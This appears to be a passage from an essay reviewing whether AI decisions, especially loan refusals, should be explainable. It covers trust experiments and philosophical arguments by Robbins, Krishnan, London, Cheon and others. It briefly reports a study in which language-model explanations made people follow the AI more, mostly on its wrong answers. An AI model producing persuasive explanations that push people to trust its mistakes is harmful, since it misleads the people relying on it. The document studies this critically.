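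Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to premise 3. They showed people models that made the same predictions but differed in how easy they were to read. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better, so in one sense they understood it. But people who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This suggests that a person can understand a model better and still be less able to tell when to trust it.

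The type of explanation also matters. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, who gave non-experts tasks based on income data and short biographies. Some participants saw which inputs had mattered most to the AI, and others saw similar past cases. Only the similar cases improved overall performance. On the income task, people who saw the important inputs did worse than the control group. A lender might help its officers more by showing them two similar past borrowers, and whether they repaid, than by showing them SHAP values. The OECD's suggestion of comparing an applicant with someone who got a different result is also an explanation by example, but Chen and colleagues did not test such explanations on people who had been refused anything.

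Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied widely between studies, and they estimated that about 78% of this variation came from real differences rather than chance. The paper has some reporting problems, including two very different test statistics for what seems to be the same result.

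A larger problem is that the correlation doesn't separate two ways of gaining trust that Atf and Lewis distinguish. In "trust enforcement", people see selected information meant to make them trust a system, whereas in "trust empowerment" they get all the relevant information and decide for themselves. A study in which explanations persuaded people to trust a bad model would therefore make explainability look more successful.

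### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments show more clearly that people can trust a system more without making better decisions. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made loan decisions with the help of AI, in 15 scenarios per system. The average trust rating was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with a contextual one and 4.22 with an interactive one. The difference between the first and last is very large, about 1.8 standard deviations. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better matched the quality of the system. This is worrying if the aim is warranted trust, because most applicants are novices.

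*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured accuracy as well as confidence. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% |
| With the AI's answer and an explanation | 48.8% |

Participants became more confident during the experiment, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. They had heard that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so if it performed as usual, they would have done much better by always accepting its answer. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Some may also have made up their minds before seeing the explanation, which always came last.

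In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when they saw explanations written by a language model, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong answers. People who saw only the AI's prediction were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In this respect, the explanations resemble the persuasive ones in the loan officer example. The analysis was not the study's main test, so other researchers would need to repeat it.

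These results weaken premise 3, at least if "understanding" means knowing when to rely on a system. They also suggest that explainability is a poor proxy for how well people make decisions with AI. But the participants were making decisions with AI advice, as a loan officer would. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can recognise that the payment was not hers, and none of these experiments tested this use of explanations.

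### Statements of purpose and limitations

A technology's purpose may affect whether people trust it. *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (2020) uses a framework in which trust in a technology depends on its purpose, performance and process. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on residents' trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, not a company seeking profit, had made it.

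*Social Explainability of AI* (2022) comes closer to a direct test. It compared technical explanations, "social" explanations of the institutions around an AI system, and a combination of the two. Among people with low digital literacy, social explanations produced the most trust and purely technical ones the least. People with higher digital literacy trusted the system more when they had more technical information. Overall, the combination seemed to build more trust than social explanations alone.

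But information about institutions is not a statement of purpose, and the study again measured trust, not whether the trust was warranted. A lender with bad intentions could also describe its institutions attractively. The experiments above therefore do not show whether statements of purpose or limitations help people rely on AI at the right times. The participants who heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time had received a simple statement of its limitations, but the reported results do not compare them with people who had received no such statement.

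A direct test would not be hard to design. A lender could tell half of its loan officers that the score is less reliable for applicants with short credit histories, and give all of them old applications whose outcomes it knows. If the warning helps, the officers who received it should overrule more of the model's mistakes about those applicants without overruling more of its correct decisions. The lender could test a statement of purpose the same way. Officers who know that the score predicts only whether someone will fall three months behind might be less likely to use it for something else, such as judging whether a borrower will repay early.

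## Whether AI should have to be explainable at all

Several philosophers reject a general requirement that AI be explainable. They think, for example, that a lender should not always have to explain a score if it has tested when its officers should rely on that score. Most accept that explanations can be useful, but some think a general requirement would do harm.

### Decisions that need explaining

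Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, regardless of who or what makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself because she has hurt someone, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be odd to insist that children in general be "explicable", and Robbins thinks a principle of explicable AI makes the same mistake. Some versions of the principle cover only decisions that significantly affect people. Robbins replies that once someone has specified which decisions those are, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

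Robbins thinks that refusing a loan is one of the decisions that need explaining. He concludes that lenders should not use opaque machine learning to refuse loans at all, and should automate the decision only with rules that people have written. This is stricter than the laws described above, which generally let a lender use a complex model if the lender can explain the result. American law already bases the duty to explain on the decision, as Robbins wants, since Regulation B requires reasons for a refusal whether a model or a loan officer made it.

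Suppose a bank uses machine learning to spot stolen cards. When the model flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made it. Robbins sees no reason to require an explanation here, because the customer makes the final decision and all that matters is how well the model performs. This seems right for a single locked card. It is less clear if the bank locks the same customer's card every month, or locks cards in one district far more often than elsewhere, because the stakes then depend on the pattern as well as on each decision.

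Robbins's other low-risk example is software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He writes that it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators may come to assume that nobody is in cardiac arrest unless the software raises an alert. False alarms could also send an ambulance to the wrong patient first.

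These are reasons to test the operators and the software together. Explaining each alert would probably just slow the operators down. But nobody can call the software low-risk without purpose-level information about what it is for and how people will use it. Robbins also thinks that information about a system's training data, tests and designers' intentions may help society decide where to use the system, though he does not count such information as explicability.

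Robbins also thinks that explanations should mainly go to the loan officer, who needs them to control the decision. He argues that an applicant refused because of a high ratio of debt to income cannot tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal. Cheon replies that explanations have purposes other than control, and that applicants may need one even if it is not enough for them to judge the decision. The applicant may also know something the officer doesn't, such as that she paid off one of the debts last year.

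### The catch

The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns decisions that do need explaining. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation gives someone control over a decision only if she can tell whether its reasons are acceptable.
2. She can tell this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program.
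4. So wherever an explanation would give control, machine learning is unnecessary.

Robbins imagines a model that refuses a man a loan because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer would reject this explanation. She might accept one that cited the applicant's debts, savings, income and rent, but then the lender could have written a rule based on those four facts instead of using a model.

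The loan formula shows the problem with the third step. A credit committee may know that it can consider income and missed payments but not height. It may still not know whether a missed payment should lower a score by 20 points or 60, or whether it is a worse sign in someone who has just moved. A computer can estimate both by fitting a model to old loans.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes a similar objection. People can tell whether someone drives well, or has recognised a cat on the right basis, although nobody can write full rules for either. Programmers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write. The objection also applies to the stolen-card model, even though Robbins does not think anyone needs to check its reasons. Bank staff can see that a purchase in a country the customer has never visited is a sensible reason for suspicion, but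 they could not write a rule that catches as many thieves as the model does.

Robbins has a better answer for credit, where the inputs already have names. The lender can fit a formula that people can read without a separate explanation. But that supports using readable models, as Rudin recommends, and these can still learn from data.

The catch also leaves out considerations that nobody has judged yet. Robbins discusses a medical model that relies on a very specific eye colour. Researchers could test whether the colour is associated with the disease, and if it is, doctors or an ordinary program could use it from then on. He counts this as a gain in knowledge that creates no moral duty to explain. In lending, the gain in knowledge is harder to separate from the duty to explain. If a model gave points for installing a web browser, more data could show whether the pattern was real but not whether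 it was fair to refuse people because of it. Nobody would ask whether it was fair without first learning that the model used browsers.

### Whether post-hoc explanations have any ethical value

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. He first considers outputs that people can verify. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is, and no one needs to know why the model classified it that way. Similarly, people can judge a strange chess move by whether it helps to win the game.

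Other outputs have no such test. If a model picks someone as the best candidate for a job and she does well, someone else might still have done better. Robbins treats a refused loan the same way. In these cases people need to judge the considerations behind the output, and he thinks post-hoc methods cannot reveal them. He compares using such a method to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

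Verifying a model's outputs works less well than it seems to, because it can miss some errors. A biopsy checks the moles that the model classifies as cancerous, but a patient whose mole it classifies as harmless may go home without one. Lenders likewise have difficulty learning whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

Robbins also argues that nobody can judge whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful, just as nobody can judge a translation from a language they cannot read. Durán and Jongsma had made a related argument about medical AI in 2021, that a tool that explains a black box itself needs explaining, and so does whatever explains the tool. Buijsman replies that some methods stop this regress because they correctly describe part of the model's behaviour. For example, the lender can check a counterfactual by running the altered application, whereas the outside committee cannot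 rerun the hiring. Robbins's worry is more serious for approximations such as LIME.

The phrase "no ethical value" is therefore too strong, since a tested counterfactual can help an applicant find an error in her record. Robbins could answer that a copy of her file would do this better, and he might be right. The question would then be whether explanations are worth requiring when something else would serve the same purpose.

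### Other means to the same ends

Krishnan asks this question in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Buijsman reviews the main goals that Krishnan says people have for making models interpretable, and the other ways to achieve them.

One purpose of explainability is to justify belief in a model's outputs. Krishnan draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. Buijsman replies that a model can be reliable in general and wrong about unusual cases. Suppose a fruit farmer who gets paid once a year, after the harvest, applies for a loan, and the lender uses a model to analyze her bank statements. Separate software could warn that she is unlike past borrowers, but the lender would have to look at how the model processed her statements to learn whether it had handled her yearly payment correctly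 or treated eleven months without pay as unemployment. Buijsman admits that whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question, and the experiments on loan decisions and similar tasks are not encouraging.

Krishnan's case is strongest on discrimination. Auditors can compare outcomes between groups, look for bias in the training data, and test the model on artificial data without following its steps. Amazon found the fault in its CV-screening tool by testing it. Krishnan calls interpretability "one tool among many" for this purpose. Buijsman largely agrees, but adds that the other tools are not guaranteed to catch every problem.

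People also want explanations so that they can weigh a model's output against other evidence. Suppose a loan officer and a model are each right about 80% of applications. If they rely on different information and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%. If they rely on the same information and always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree.

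The officer therefore needs to know which indicators the model uses. Krishnan thinks people can find this out by examining the training data and testing which features the model tracks, without following each step of the calculation. Buijsman objects that this is not enough when the officer and the model use the same indicators but disagree, because then someone has to decide which of them weighed the indicators better.

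Finding out which features a model tracks, though, is already a technical explanation under many of the definitions in policy documents. ISO/IEC asks only for the important factors behind a result. Krishnan has a good argument against requiring that people be able to follow every step of a model, but few laws require that. Krishnan's argument against requiring lenders to report which factors affected their decisions is much weaker.

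The argument also assumes that explanation is always a means to something else. That may be true of Vredenburgh's case for explanation as a way to support self-advocacy, which holds only if there is no better alternative. But a public body with a legal duty to state its reasons cannot fulfil that duty by showing that its decisions are usually correct.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London compared AI with medicine in 2019. As Buijsman recounts, London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

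London concludes that hospitals should judge a model by careful tests of its accuracy, and that a blanket preference for simpler models could lead to deaths. If a readable model found 90 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one found 94, a hospital required to use the readable model would miss four more in every 100. Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* disputes the assumption behind such examples, calling it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". A trade-off may still exist in a particular case, and a hospital that measured one would have to decide whether readability was worth the additional missed cancers.

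Buijsman replies that AI systems help make decisions, whereas lithium is something doctors make decisions about. A psychiatrist who does not know how lithium works can still give her reasons for prescribing it, such as its success in trials and with patients who had similar symptoms. This suggests that people can do without knowing the mechanism more easily than they can do without reasons. Similarly, a lender may not know why frequent movers default more, but it can say that it considered an applicant's recent move and report what its records show about such borrowers.

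London's proposals also include much of what the purpose-level reading requires. Developers would specify the tasks a model had passed tests for, much as regulators specify the conditions doctors can prescribe a drug for, and would discourage other uses. London would have limited the pneumonia model this way. London also thinks a readable model might even encourage misuse, because people may mistake a pattern they can see for a cause.

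The comparison with medicine is weaker for loans. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, which is what they want, but a test of a credit model measures the outcome the lender wants. The test also doesn't show whether the model is fair, as Cheon argued about pills.

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews the published reasons for and against requiring explainability, and finds no clear agreement on whether healthcare AI needs post-hoc explanations or readable models. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) presents arguments for the requirement alongside rebuttals. According to one rebuttal, patients have traditionally had a right to know which technology their doctors will use, and its benefits, risks and costs, but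 not exactly how it works. That right would not cover most technical explanations.

### A standard that people do not meet

London also observed that doctors' own judgments are often opaque. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make this into a general argument. They agree that transparency and explainability matter, but worry that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in two premises and a conclusion:

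1. Human decision-makers are no more transparent than opaque AI.
2. If that is so, nobody should be concerned that opaque AI ought to be more transparent.
3. So nobody should have this concern.

The first premise has some support from psychology, since the reasons people give for their decisions often differ from what caused them. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to unexplained decisions by algorithms than by humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If they are right, the double standard is partly based on a mistaken belief.

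Adams (2023) answers in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* that human decisions are easier to explain than this suggests, because others can find reasons that the decision-maker cannot give. If a loan officer cannot say why she refused someone, her supervisor can look at her training, the lender's manual and the habits of her office. Adams thinks AI systems do not reliably absorb social norms as the officer does. The reply is useful but limited, because the manual will not show that the officer disliked the applicant's accent, and an investigator can also study the office that built a model.

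The second premise is the weaker one. If loan officers and models are equally opaque, the lender could try to make both more transparent. There are also good reasons to require more transparency from the model. A fault in the model may affect every applicant in the country, while an officer's prejudice affects only the applications she handles. The lender can rerun the model with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an officer. It can also often choose a more readable model, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out, but it has no such choice about how its officers think. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

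Holding AI only to the standards that already apply to people would still require explanations for some decisions. Employers and doctors may not have to explain every decision, but American loan officers must give reasons for refusing a loan, and Brazilian judges must give reasons for their rulings. Anyone using AI to make those loan or court decisions would have to justify them too.

The psychological evidence adds to the worry about reasons written after a decision, since it suggests that even a loan officer's sincere letter may not give her real reason for refusing a loan.

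### Which kinds of explanation the arguments affect

Most of these arguments are about technical explanation, even when their conclusions are more general.

| Argument | Technical explanation | Purpose-level explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some decisions need explaining (Robbins) | Unnecessary for low-stakes uses | Still needed to establish that a use is low-stakes | Unnecessary for low-stakes uses |
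| The catch (Robbins) | Affected, though less for readable models | Unaffected | Unaffected, since the argument assumes that people can recognise good reasons |
| Other means will do (Krishnan) | Affected where it means following every step | Affected if an auditor could use the information better than the applicant | Unaffected where the law requires reasons |
| Test results are enough (London) | Affected | Supported, since tests must match the intended use | Partly affected, because results can be a reason to use a model but cannot show that a decision is lawful |
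| People are opaque too (Zerilli and colleagues) | Affected | Mostly unaffected | Affected, because stated reasons may be invented |

Krishnan's question is hardest to answer for purpose-level explanation. A refused applicant can do little with the minutes of the meeting where the lender chose its cutoff, whereas a regulator who read them could order the lender to change the cutoff. This is a reason to give such records to the regulator, and possibly to no one else, but the lender would still have to write them.

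### A principle or a means

*AI4People* added explicability to the four principles of bioethics in 2018, and critics have asked whether it belongs there. Cortese and colleagues (2022) accept that explainability is a new and important ethical concern but deny that it is a principle in itself. They regard it as knowledge people need to apply the other principles, or as a demand that follows from those principles.

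In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Ursin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after examining the positions of radiologists' associations. They argue that doctors should explain AI because doing so helps prevent harm, lets patients give informed consent, and gives them a fair chance to appeal. The same reasons apply to our lender. An explanation may reveal that the missed payment was not the applicant's, help her decide whether to apply again, and give her something to appeal against. The four older principles already cover these reasons for explaining a decision.

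Adams replies that the critics expect too much of a principle. In the early version of the bioethics framework, principles stood midway between moral theories and practical decisions, and people with different theories could accept them. They did not have to be the most general moral truths. Explicability could have this status too, since any plausible theory will hold that professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for the harm they do with them. Adams also cites a precedent, Joseph DeMarco's proposed "mutuality principle", under which people should look for ways to make the other four principles support one another instead of conflicting. DeMarco argues that this principle does not follow from the other four, even though it is about them.

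Adams makes a reasonable case that "principle" is an acceptable word, but the choice of word may matter less than the dispute suggests. Both sides think that explicability matters because it serves other values. They are also discussing slightly different things, because explicability in *AI4People* includes accountability, while Cortese and colleagues write about explainability. A critic could show that explainability is only a means and still think that someone must be accountable for every system.

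In practice it matters more how easily other considerations can override a duty to make AI explainable. Cheon (2025) proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, which people must fulfil unless there is a good enough reason not to. Bioethicists usually regard their four principles this way. The duty would apply when machine learning assesses people's abilities, character or other attributes in ways that affect their lives, as in sentencing or hiring. Developers would share it with the organisations that order their systems and the regulators that supervise them.

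Cheon describes four considerations that could outweigh the duty:

- **Accuracy.** A hospital may prefer an opaque model that makes fewer diagnostic errors.
- **Speed.** Emergency services may have no time to produce a detailed explanation.
- **Privacy.** A full explanation of a hiring decision may expose sensitive information about an applicant.
- **Fairness.** A simple, readable model may rely on stand-ins for race or gender.

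These exceptions look narrower when we apply them to a loan. Speed is rarely a reason to withhold an explanation altogether, since the lender can decide today and explain next week. Privacy matters if the lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a neighbour who has a clean record, but the lender can leave the neighbour out. Fairness may favour a more complex model, though someone would have to compare it with the simpler one to find out. Accuracy is the most serious of the four, because a more accurate model could lead the lender to approve people whom it would wrongly refuse using the readable one.

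Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept or consent to it. This condition seems hard for a lender to meet. Applicants have good reason to accept the opaque model if only that model would give them a loan, and to object if only that model would refuse them, but nobody knows in advance which applicants these are. A lender might ask a panel of possible borrowers which model they would prefer before any of them applied, or legislators might decide on their behalf.

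A prima facie duty is more flexible than the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining a solely automated decision. It is closer to the exceptions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow for bank models that perform significantly better than simpler ones. Under either approach, the lender would have to show what it gains by using an opaque model. None of Cheon's four considerations would normally excuse the lender from saying what the model predicts, why it chose that model, and who can correct a mistake, because giving this information would not make the model less accurate.
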